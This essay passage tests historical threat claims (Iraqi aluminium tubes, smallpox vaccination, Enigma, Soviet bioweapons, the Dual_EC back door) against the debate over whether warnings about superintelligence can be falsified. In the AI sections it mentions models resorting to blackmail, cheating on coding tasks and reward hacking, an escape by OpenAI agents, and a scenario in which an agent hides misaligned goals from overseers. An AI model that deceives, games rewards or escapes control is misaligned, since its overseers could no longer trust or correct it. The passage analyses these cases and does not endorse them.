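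The main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a shipment of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The tubes were made of the same metal and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq also said the tubes were for rockets, but the CIA called this a "cover story". The commission said analysts had built a "theory that almost could not be disproved".

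Not every detail favoured the rocket explanation. The US Army's own specialists thought the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. After the war, investigators found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad. They attributed the tighter specifications to engineers who feared a demanding boss and wanted to look effective. Analysts in Washington would have struggled to guess that, but they could have compared how well each theory fitted the tubes, instead of asking only whether a centrifuge could use them.

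The story of the mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings contained many reports on the same subjects, and the commission noted that this repetition makes claims look confirmed even when every report comes from the same source.

Inspectors had returned to Iraq in autumn 2002 and were already carrying out a better test. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 without waiting for the inspectors to finish. The war killed nearly 4,500 American service members and, by conservative counts, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

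The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used those judgments (SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). Its findings therefore explain the analysts' errors but not why the country went to war.

### Vaccinating against an attack that did not come

The American government also feared that terrorists or a hostile state would release smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out in the wild by 1980. It planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers and then up to 10 million emergency and medical workers. Vaccination of civilians began on 24 January 2003.

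Smallpox could clearly kill on a huge scale, but it was uncertain whether anyone who wanted to release the virus had it, and the government published no estimate of that. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the approach of the Iraq war and the declared end of major combat both appeared to affect the vaccination programme. Reports of heart problems after vaccination then deterred volunteers further.

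By the end of October, 37,901 people had received the vaccine, under 8% of the initial target. Casey and colleagues (2005), in *Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003*, counted 822 reports of adverse events among them. A hundred were serious, including 85 hospital admissions, ten life-threatening illnesses, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. The vaccine did not necessarily cause all of these events. DVIDS's *Smallpox Vaccine Has "No Serious Side Effects," Military Study Concludes* reports 37 cases of heart inflammation in the armed forces' separate programme, about one for every 12,000 people vaccinated.

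It is hard to say whether the plan was a mistake. If all three deaths were due to the vaccine, the same death rate among 10 million people would have meant about 790 deaths. Records from the years of routine vaccination suggest one or two deaths per million, or 10 to 20 in total. Either number could be worth accepting if an attack was likely enough, but nobody could judge that without an estimate of the likelihood. To risk fewer vaccine deaths, the government could instead have stored the vaccine and trained staff to give it quickly, because it can still prevent smallpox, or make it milder, if people get it within about three days of exposure.

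The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, complained that officials never clearly explained why they had chosen smallpox as a primary target or why vaccination was urgent. When the numbers fell short, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that the programme was "not about a number" but about preparedness. Relias Media's *IOM* notes that the agency had not yet defined preparedness. Without a definition, no result could show that the effort had failed or gone far enough.

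No attack has come. This counts slightly against the fear, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary in 2002.

### The cipher the Germans trusted

Germany's armed forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. In 1939 they found decrypted messages and other evidence that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma messages. Meyer recounts in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article the NSA has declassified, that captured documents and interrogations did not reveal how the Poles had done it. The Germans changed some procedures and dropped the matter.

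In August 1943 an agent inside the US Navy reported that the Americans were reading messages to German submarines. Meyer describes a crisis over the security of the ciphers, but it had little effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007). Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that by the end of the war British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had broken more than 200 networks of Enigma keys, though many only irregularly or temporarily. Germany's wartime code makers accepted this only in 1974, when the British government announced it.

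The Germans had not been careless about Enigma's security. Christos Military and Intelligence Corner (2014) explains that they assumed the enemy would capture some machines and lists of settings. They could therefore blame any leak on a capture, which was comforting because captured lists stop working when the settings change. The army, navy, air force and high command each had their own codebreakers, who disagreed about whether an enemy could break Enigma without captured keys. Historians have still not studied all the records of their investigations.

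The Allies also worked to keep the other explanations believable. Before attacking a convoy they had located from a decrypted message, they often sent a reconnaissance plane where the crew would see it. A German officer who then concluded that the plane had found the convoy was reasoning sensibly from evidence the Allies had supplied.

To test directly whether the Allies were reading Enigma, the Germans could have invented a meeting of submarines, mentioned it only in Enigma messages, and watched to see whether Allied forces turned up. The test might still have failed, because the Allies tried not to act on decrypted messages alone.

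The German navy did take one precaution that worked, adding a fourth rotor to its submarines' Enigma machines in February 1942. For most of that year, the British could hardly read the submarines' messages. The Germans benefited from the change without needing to be sure that the British had broken Enigma.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes a 1965 CIA study of whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. The CIA had much less information about these than about Soviet nuclear or chemical weapons, and suggested that the reason might be that there was no offensive programme. The study also noted that people seemed to be living downwind of a suspected test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, but the CIA knew almost nothing about the island and asked for more intelligence. Because the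 CIA had hardly searched, its failure to find much was only weak evidence that no programme existed.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly pursued them through a network of supposedly civilian institutes. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed 68 people, according to The Guardian (2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the CIA suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory.

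The agency asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine its case. Records at the National Security Archive show that the agency's analysts supposed victims had caught the disease in two ways, to explain why people had kept dying for nearly two months. Meselson objected that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and he doubted the second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. He was right to question that part of the argument, but for years he also found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city. In 1994 they showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

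By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, had revealed its wider scope. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on a form of plague that people would catch by breathing it in. The Spectator (1993) reports that Russia's president later admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April 1992 the president ordered an end to offensive research, but historians quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program* write that his order was "not obeyed".

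The programme ran for at least 14 years after the treaty took effect in 1975 before Western governments had an inside account of it. Had they been certain earlier, they could have pressed harder for inspections, which the treaty does not provide for. But restarting their own programmes on suspicion alone would have broken the treaty, perhaps over a false alarm.

### A suspected back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved four methods of generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It starts with a secret number, *s*, and two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse this. Slightly simplified, each round has two steps:

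1. The generator outputs *s* × *Q*.
2. It calculates *s* × *P* and uses the result as its next secret number.

An eavesdropper who sees *s* × *Q* cannot work out *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a number *d* and set *P* equal to *d* × *Q*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

Someone who knows *d* can compute the generator's next secret number and use it to predict every later output. Nobody else can find *d* or tell whether anyone knows it.

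In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the weakness in Dual EC DRBG at a cryptography conference. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, wrote that it "can only be described as a backdoor". Two other cryptographers had already described the mechanism in a 2005 patent application, according to the encyclopedia article *Dual EC DRBG*. Asecuritysite's *Assange, Snowden and the Trap Door* (2019) quotes the NSA's research director as saying that members of a standards committee had raised the concern while drafting the standard.

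The critics had shown that a back door was possible, but not that the NSA had kept a key to it. The NSA could have answered them by choosing the constants in a way that anyone could verify was random. Anyone who was worried could use one of the other three methods instead, with almost no drawback. Some companies nevertheless built Dual_EC into their products.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which indicated that the NSA had become the sole editor of the standard and had put a back door in it. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports that NIST denied it would ever deliberately weaken a standard, but "strongly" advised people to stop using this one. NIST later withdrew it. The cryptographer Matthew Green calls the suspicion "effectively confirmed" in Cryptography Engineering's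 *The strange story of "Extended Random"*. The back door remains very probable but unproved, because nobody has published *d*.

One consequence of the delay emerged in 2015, when the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of the Dual_EC constants with their own. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that the Dual_EC affair also made some governments and companies more eager to write their own standards instead of relying on NIST's.

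### What people could have noticed at the time

Before they knew whether a threat claim was true, officials in 1960 or 2002 could ask whether anyone had shown how the threat would work, whether anyone had independent access to the evidence, who would gain if people believed the claim, and whether they could undo their own response.

| Claim | Outcome | Mechanism shown? | Independent access at the time | Who gained from belief | Could people undo the response? |
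|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | False | Yes for one missile, no for hundreds | Partial, then satellites from 1960 | Air Force, missile makers, Eisenhower's opponents | Partly |
| Soviet submarine detection (Team B) | Mostly unsupported | Only at short range | Little | Supporters of rearmament | Partly |
| Iraqi weapons | False | Weakly, by tubes that suited rockets better | UN inspectors, until 1998 and from late 2002 | Supporters of an invasion | No |
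| Smallpox attack | None came | Yes | None in public | Biodefence programmes | Yes, except for the injuries |
| Allies reading Enigma | True | No, but there were decrypted messages | Captured papers, one agent | Few; cipher officials gained from disbelief | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | True | Partly, by the outbreak | Almost none before 1989 | Opponents of arms control | Depends on the response |
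| Dual_EC back door | Very probably true | Yes | Anyone could check the mathematics | Few | Yes |

A demonstrated mechanism was useful but did not separate the true claims from the false ones. Shumow and Ferguson had one, and so did the officials who feared smallpox. A mechanism shows that an opponent could do harm in a certain way, but not that he is doing so or intends to. In 1939 the Germans made the reverse mistake when they found Polish decrypts of their own messages but let the matter rest, partly because they couldn't see how the Poles had read them.

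Independent access to the evidence worked better. Satellites showed that the missile forecasts were wrong, inspectors in Iraq correctly judged the tubes, and any competent mathematician could check the argument about Dual_EC. But the sources have to be independent, and Curveball's many reports were no stronger evidence than one because they all came from him. Access to part of the evidence may not be enough. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still thought, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

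Asking who gains from a claim helps in choosing which claims to check, but it is a poor way to tell whether a claim is false. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and its forecasts were the highest. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money, so they had a reason to forecast low. Kaplan writes that many people dismissed their figures partly for that reason, although those figures were the closest to the truth. An interest in *disbelieving* a threat is easier to overlook. Some of the German officials who judged whether Enigma was safe, for example, were also responsible for keeping it safe.

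The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether people can undo the response, though that has no bearing on whether the threat is real. Avoiding Dual_EC had so few drawbacks that even a slight suspicion justified it, by the same calculation that determined when the villagers should dig. Invading Iraq needed far better evidence than a hypothesis that had come to seem certain through repetition, especially since the inspectors could have had a few more months. Many wasteful responses are less dramatic, such as weapons programmes and password rules, which tend to outlast the reasons for them.

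The cases also share a way of reasoning. When the evidence went against them, Air Force officers explained it with monasteries, CIA analysts with a cover story, and German investigators with another captured list of settings. Each explanation was possible, and the Germans used theirs to deny a real threat. The CIA's missile analysts did better because they had worked out what a large programme would require, including tests and workers, and lowered their forecast when they didn't find these.

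### Why the cases are a limited guide

These cases are a biased sample because they are well known only because their outcomes are known. A defector or a leaked document may eventually expose a real hidden programme, but a nonexistent one can remain under suspicion for decades because nobody can search every possible site. The sample also omits secrets that nobody ever discovered and the many warnings that people checked quietly and dropped. We therefore can't use the four false or inflated claims among these seven to estimate how often such warnings are false in general.

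Most of the cases also concern opponents who were hiding, not opponents who did not exist yet. A good enough search could have settled whether the Iraqi weapons existed in 2002. Even the missile forecasts, which were about the future, depended on factories and test flights that people could count at the time. The smallpox campaign comes closest to the case of a future opponent, but we can learn the least from its outcome about whether the original fear was reasonable. If nobody has built the opponent yet, no defector can describe it, and satellites can photograph only the work that might lead to it.

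## The argument over whether predictions about superintelligence can be falsified

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so people who disagree about it argue over what a sound theory of it should already have predicted. Barnett and colleagues made the fullest case for the critics of superintelligence warnings in November 2025. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, and they open by saying that their own critics think their work will destroy the world. They therefore gain if people disbelieve the warnings, but American generals and admirals had a similar interest in low missile forecasts, and those forecasts turned out to be closest to the truth.

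### The critics' case

Their target is the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals very different from ours. Once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The case against this theory goes roughly as follows:

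1. The theory is about current training methods, so it should tell us something about the AI systems we already have.
2. Those systems mostly behave well, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat their good behaviour as very weak evidence.
3. When the systems behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count it in their favour, although they made no clear prediction beforehand.
4. A theory that makes testable predictions only about a future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".
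5. Engineers will meet many systems of intermediate power first, and can correct problems as they appear.
6. So nobody should be highly confident of extinction, or base public policy on the theory.

Barnett and colleagues ask only for a theory supported by evidence from systems that people can examine now, not for proof in the form of an existing hostile superintelligence. They compare the book to theology, and think even belief in a flat Earth is closer to science because it at least starts from observations.

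The complaint is older than their essay. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Barnett made the complaint more precisely in a 2024 comment on MIRI's plans. By his account, several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a theory that justifies such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the disaster. In *JDP Reviews IABIED*, jdp accuses Yudkowsky and others of "almost unfalsifiable" arguments about a "shoggoth of the gaps". The shoggoth, a fictional monster, stands for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner, and jdp's phrase suggests that they always place it wherever nobody has looked yet.

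### Cookies and trained politeness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we learn little from good behaviour such as a chatbot's insistence that it is friendly, because developers trained the chatbot "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing".

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible, even if one could say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. Barnett and colleagues think the same of the theory that today's AI systems are hiding murderous goals.

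They are right that a mere possibility isn't evidence. But we dismiss the poisoning theory because we know that very few coworkers poison anyone, and we have no comparable record for superintelligent machines. The coworker also chose to bake, whereas a chatbot is trained to give friendly answers. Suppose that a chatbot with good goals gives a friendly answer 99% of the time, and that one with bad goals, after the same training, does so 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, so a friendly answer is very weak evidence of good goals. A million more friendly answers may not help much, since they all come from the same training.

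The behavior of AI systems with real tools is better evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that people give these systems new tools and tasks every day and "rarely, if ever" catch them plotting to kill everyone. They say the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. S.K., who posted a line-by-line reply to the essay on LessWrong, answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

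That is a fair answer about takeovers, but if bad goals are common, systems that are not yet good at hiding them should show smaller and clumsier signs of them. A defender who says the theory predicts no such signs can't then cite incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as support.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of incident, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They write that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail and cheat too, and that Hitler was human, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. S.K. counters with stranger examples, such as a version of ChatGPT that became preoccupied with spirals.

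Neither theory is precise enough to settle this argument. Humans have done almost every kind of harm, so "human drives" would fit nearly any misconduct, while "alien drives" can fit the same misconduct and anything odder. The incidents would favour one theory over the other only if each side had predicted some behaviour that the other did not expect. If the six kinds of incident support the theory, their absence would have counted against it, and its defenders should be able to say by how much.

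Whether an AI's faults count as human may matter less than either side suggests. When someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader objected that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. If so, showing that an AI's faults are human does not show that it would be safe with much more power.

### Before and after

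The book's main defence is that the risk is one-shot. Before some point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried, so engineers can only test beforehand. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

Barnett and colleagues question whether there will be a sharp line between AI systems that people can easily switch off and ones that could easily take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily, yet could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. Similarly, they argue that many generations of genetic engineering might produce people who could defeat everyone else, but we could learn from the earlier generations.

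A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. However smoothly AI improves, the commenter argued, people must still take what they learned from failures they could observe and apply it where "failure kills the observer".

Both arguments have force. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safety method that works on one generation of AI has a 2% chance of failing on the next. If engineers jumped ten generations at once, the chance of a failure somewhere along the way would be about 18%. If they went one generation at a time and repaired every failure, the risk would be only 2% when they first built a system that could kill everyone. The commenter's reply leaves out this large improvement. But every later generation could kill everyone too, and over 20 more generations the chance of at least one failure would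 be about 33%. That total would be lower if the risk fell with experience, and higher if AI began to improve in larger jumps.

The calculation also assumes that engineers notice the failures. S.K. uses the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, to illustrate how they might not. In the scenario, a company trains a series of ever more capable agents, and one develops the wrong goals. Nobody notices because it no longer reasons in text that people can read. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it does identify something people can check, which is whether such systems still reason in readable English. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that the outlook would be considerably better if they did.

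### Predicting the winner without the moves

The before-and-after argument explains why nobody can run the final test, but not why the theory predicts so little about the years before it. Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future.

There are real examples of what Yudkowsky means. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. His own favourite example is chess, where anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading program, will beat a human opponent, even though nobody can predict its moves.

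These forecasts are credible because people have tested the theories behind them on easier cases. Chess players have ratings, and under the standard formula a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Millions of games between players of similar strength could have shown that the formula was wrong. Nobody has a comparable formula for conflicts between humans and AI.

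Barnett had other objections to the comparison. Chess has two players who want opposite things and agree on what winning means. He asked why we should treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as the other, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just owning more than we do. The starting position also matters, since a grandmaster who began with an extra queen and two extra rooks would beat any program. Safety measures are attempts to give people that kind of advantage, and Stockfish's wins from an equal position don't rule out that such an advantage would be enough.

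Others in the discussion reasonably suggested that MIRI should make some predictions that follow from its particular theory of the endpoint, even though it can't be expected to forecast every development in AI. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month without being able to say what colour it is.

Defenders also argue that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis implied that the evidence would be there. Suppose someone had argued, before the invention of the telescope, that other planets had moons. Nobody would have seen those moons even if they existed, so the lack of sightings would not have counted against the idea, though a sceptic could still have thought it unlikely to begin with.

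This is correct, and for the same reason fifty clean audits gave the ministry no evidence about a spy service that did not exist yet. But it shows only that the lack of evidence does not make the hypothesis less probable. Before telescopes, people could just as easily have guessed that men lived on the planets, and the lack of evidence would not have counted against that either. The defender who gave the telescope example rightly drew only a modest conclusion from it, and thought that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake.

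### Whether a theory can be unfalsifiable on its own

Kokotajlo, who shares many of MIRI's worries in a milder form, rejected the charge of unfalsifiability. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two rival theories, so calling one unfalsifiable means that both predict the same observations and the other is equally unfalsifiable. He thought people should instead say that, unfortunately for everyone, the theory that AI will kill us makes the same predictions as the theory that it won't, until it is nearly too late.

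A commenter replied that a claim can be falsifiable even if its opposite is not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the claim "Jesus will not come again" is false, but if he doesn't, "Jesus will come again" could still be true. Kokotajlo answered that if Jesus will come again, there is at least a small chance he comes tomorrow, so each day without a Second Coming is slight evidence against the claim that he will.

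Suppose the first claim implies a one in 100,000 chance of an appearance on any given day. Someone who starts out undecided between the two claims and sees no appearance in a century should lower their confidence in the first from 50% to about 41%. A single appearance would raise it to 100%. So Kokotajlo is right that whatever counts against one claim counts in favour of the other, and the commenter is right that one of the two possible results is much stronger evidence. As with the bridge that will collapse "one day", though, a century without an appearance counts against the first claim only if the believer gives a rate.

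In the terms used here, Kokotajlo was talking about whether a claim is testable, while the commenter was talking about whether it is falsifiable. The commenter also used predictions from a 2007 essay published by MIRI to show how the two can differ in practice. One prediction, that an AI can be charismatic, was verifiable but not falsifiable. A single charming chatbot would establish it, but if the chatbots of 2025 had all been charmless, a defender could have said that a later one would do better.

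Kokotajlo thinks the charge of unfalsifiability is more useful when applied to people. He contrasts fortune-tellers, who avoid any prediction their listeners would not already make, with good forecasters, who look for disagreements and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he would not call his views "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made so many detailed forecasts.

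Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. In the 2026 replies to Barnett and colleagues, two readers discussed a way around this. The sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and if disaster had not come by the end of 2034, the pessimist would pay back $2,000, adjusted for the rise in share prices. A pessimist should like these terms if they think the chance of never having to repay is above 50%. Other people could learn from such a bet how confident the two are, but not which of them has the better theory.

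### Why predictions made beforehand may count for more

Yudkowsky had argued about advance predictions in a written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes an agent that, for each action, multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a thief values a painting at 100 and a prison sentence at −300. If he has an 80% chance of getting away, stealing the painting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so he tries. If a new guard cuts that chance to 70%, the total falls to −20, and he gives up or looks for another way in.

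Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to behave roughly like this agent. He gave a small-scale example of the circumvention claim, in which a rule stops someone from making money in one way. The theory predicts that the person will look for another way that avoids the rule.

Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made in advance with the theory. Yudkowsky said there were few, because people already knew most of what it implied. Evolutionary psychology has the same trouble. It implies that people will enjoy sex, but anyone who hears this calls it common sense. Ngo objected that people have often overestimated how strongly known facts support an elegant theory, and that making predictions first is almost the only reliable protection. In a later comment he compared the problem to using fluid dynamics to explain the economy because money "flows".

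Yudkowsky answered that we have only two examples of general problem-solvers to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and must reason from them as well as we can. He said a person lost in a forest should still try to work out which way is north, even without a tested theory of forests. He granted that such a guess deserves less confidence than a map.

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting new facts than from being built around facts already known, which is called accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes both sides. John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists cared whether the theory or the facts came first, since the facts fit the theory equally well either way.

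Patrick Maher's example suggests that it can matter whether a prediction is made before the evidence comes in. One man watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the apparently random results, and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another man predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. We would trust only the second man about the 100th toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so he almost certainly has some method.

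Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust both men about the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Yudkowsky and Ngo had a similar disagreement about whether a pattern is clear. Yudkowsky thinks the pattern in how capable agents behave is simple enough to see from known cases. Ngo doubts that the theory is defined well enough, outside a few artificial settings, for anyone to tell whether it fits.

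Whether a theory came before or after the evidence matters most when outsiders can't inspect how it was built. People who already know the facts can adjust a theory until it fits. For example, the phlogiston theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When its supporters learned that some things gain weight when they burn, they suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. A successful prediction gives some assurance that nobody has adjusted the theory in this way. We don't need this assurance when the method is open and sound. If we draw many tickets from an urn and 30% are black, we have good support for estimating that about 30% of all the tickets are black, even though we took the estimate directly from the draws.

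Old evidence can also strongly support a theory if it follows from the theory's central idea without adjustment. Astronomers had known for centuries that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Copernicus's central idea, that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, explained this directly, because the Earth overtakes other planets as they move. The older theory needed extra circles to account for it. John Worrall argues that evidence used to set an adjustable part of a theory supports the adjusted version only if there are separate reasons to believe the central idea.

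By this standard, the incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares list give their theory only limited support. They write that AI systems steer in directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness", but this leaves open where and how often the two will differ. The incidents help fill in those details, but they do not show that the remaining differences would become fatal in a stronger system.

In a comment on the published dialogue, John Wentworth gave the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Many bacteria can turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, and the theory predicts that they won't waste energy by doing both at once. More generally, it should be possible to assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products. If biologists find an exception, they should also find some benefit that the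 calculation left out. Wentworth said that if there were no such benefit, the exception would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example. But a successful prediction would support the theory only for organisms shaped by natural selection, and applying it to AI systems trained by engineers would still require a separate argument.

A small change in wording can also make a prediction unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, so the original prediction failed, but nothing could have refuted the revised one. He had also said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that could hold humanlike conversations,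 and those now exist. He can't claim much credit for this, because he would not have been wrong if they had never appeared.

People also dispute who deserves credit for the predictions that came true. In the 2026 discussion, one reader recalled seeing a claim that MIRI had foreseen the way AI systems now exploit flaws in how developers score them, and pointed out that researchers had observed this long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. This history is a good reason not to treat MIRI as uniquely far-sighted, but the evidence that AI systems exploit such flaws is stronger if people have been seeing it since the 1990s.

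### Whether "iteration will keep AI safe" is more testable

Kokotajlo complained that MIRI's critics don't meet the standard they hold MIRI to. As he tells it, they used to say that human-level AI was not coming and would be harmless if it came. When it began to look likely, they kept saying it would be harmless and called the opposite view unfalsifiable.

A single disaster would refute the view that ordinary iteration is enough to keep AI safe. That makes this view more falsifiable, in Popper's sense, than the warning about superintelligence, but if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

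Short of that, supporters of iteration can explain away evidence as easily as their opponents can. They can say the method worked if a new model behaves well, and also if it behaves badly, because engineers found the problem in time. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is good evidence about systems whose failures people could see and survive. To extend it to systems that could hide their failures or kill everyone, they need a theory about what stays the same, just as Yudkowsky and Soares need one about what changes.

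People who argue that developers can rely on iteration could make the claim more testable by saying what would count against it. For example, they might predict that once developers fix a serious fault, it will not return in the next model in a form that is harder to detect. If faults kept returning this way, we should trust iteration less, even if none of them had yet done much harm.

A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Optimists have not settled these questions either. With so little direct evidence, people's conclusions depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start from the long record of technologies that became safer with use, and others from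 the idea that it is dangerous to build anything more powerful than humans that may have different goals.

People who agreed on the probability could still disagree about what to do. S.K. argues that if superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, people should not build it until they had made the risk negligible. Barnett puts the risk below 20% and opposes a pause, because he expects AI to save and improve a great many lives and thinks a pause would barely reduce the danger.

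### When the circumvention claim can be argued with

The most productive part of the dispute over the book is about whether AI training resembles evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two, saying that evolution selected people for having children but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is closer to how a child learns. If everyone around a child thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably come to think so too.

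S.K. answers that upbringing is much less reliable when it conflicts with strong desires, as with rules about sex. A reader in the 2026 discussion added that developers may be able to adjust every connection, but only by using a scoring rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, so their control is cruder than it sounds. The argument remains unresolved, but each reply addresses the one before it, and researchers could look for evidence on how closely an AI's behaviour follows its training.

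Other versions of the circumvention claim can be compared in the same way.

| Version of the claim | What a critic can dispute |
|---|---|
| "The AI will get out through the server that supplies its software, because that server is connected to the internet." | Whether the server is connected, and whether the AI could use it |
| "An AI that people reward for pleasing reviewers will learn to hide what reviewers dislike." | Whether hiding earns more reward than behaving well, and whether reviewers would notice |
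| "A sufficiently intelligent AI will find a way." | Very little, until somebody specifies how intelligent it is and what it can reach |

Naming a mechanism doesn't always require an experiment, but it doesn't make a claim true either. Another reader in 2026 called it silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. This objection is right if the premises are secure, but a conclusion can't be more certain than the premises it needs. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 59%, so a critic can reasonably ask for evidence about any of them.

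If the whole argument is that the AI is sufficiently intelligent, there are no separate premises to examine. The argument rules out every proposal equally, from a padlock to a system that engineers have spent ten years trying to break, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It would also rule out Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts, since a sufficiently intelligent AI could presumably find a way to remove them.

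Yudkowsky and Soares can't rely on this version either. As S.K. describes their proposal, they want to ban research into superintelligence until people have fully solved the problem of giving it the right goals. But any solution would be a safety measure, so if intelligence alone were enough to get around every safety measure, no solution could justify ending the ban. To say when the ban should end, they have to explain why some measures would work when others would fail.

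## Which parts of the AI claim can be tested in advance

The warning that a sufficiently capable AI would get around every safety measure and cause a disaster nobody could undo combines four claims:

1. People will build AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Some of those systems will pursue aims that conflict with their operators'.
3. Defences that hold against weaker systems will fail against stronger ones.
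4. People will not be able to recover from the failure.

Nobody can test all four together without running the risk, but people can already check parts of each.

| Claim | What people can observe now | What they cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
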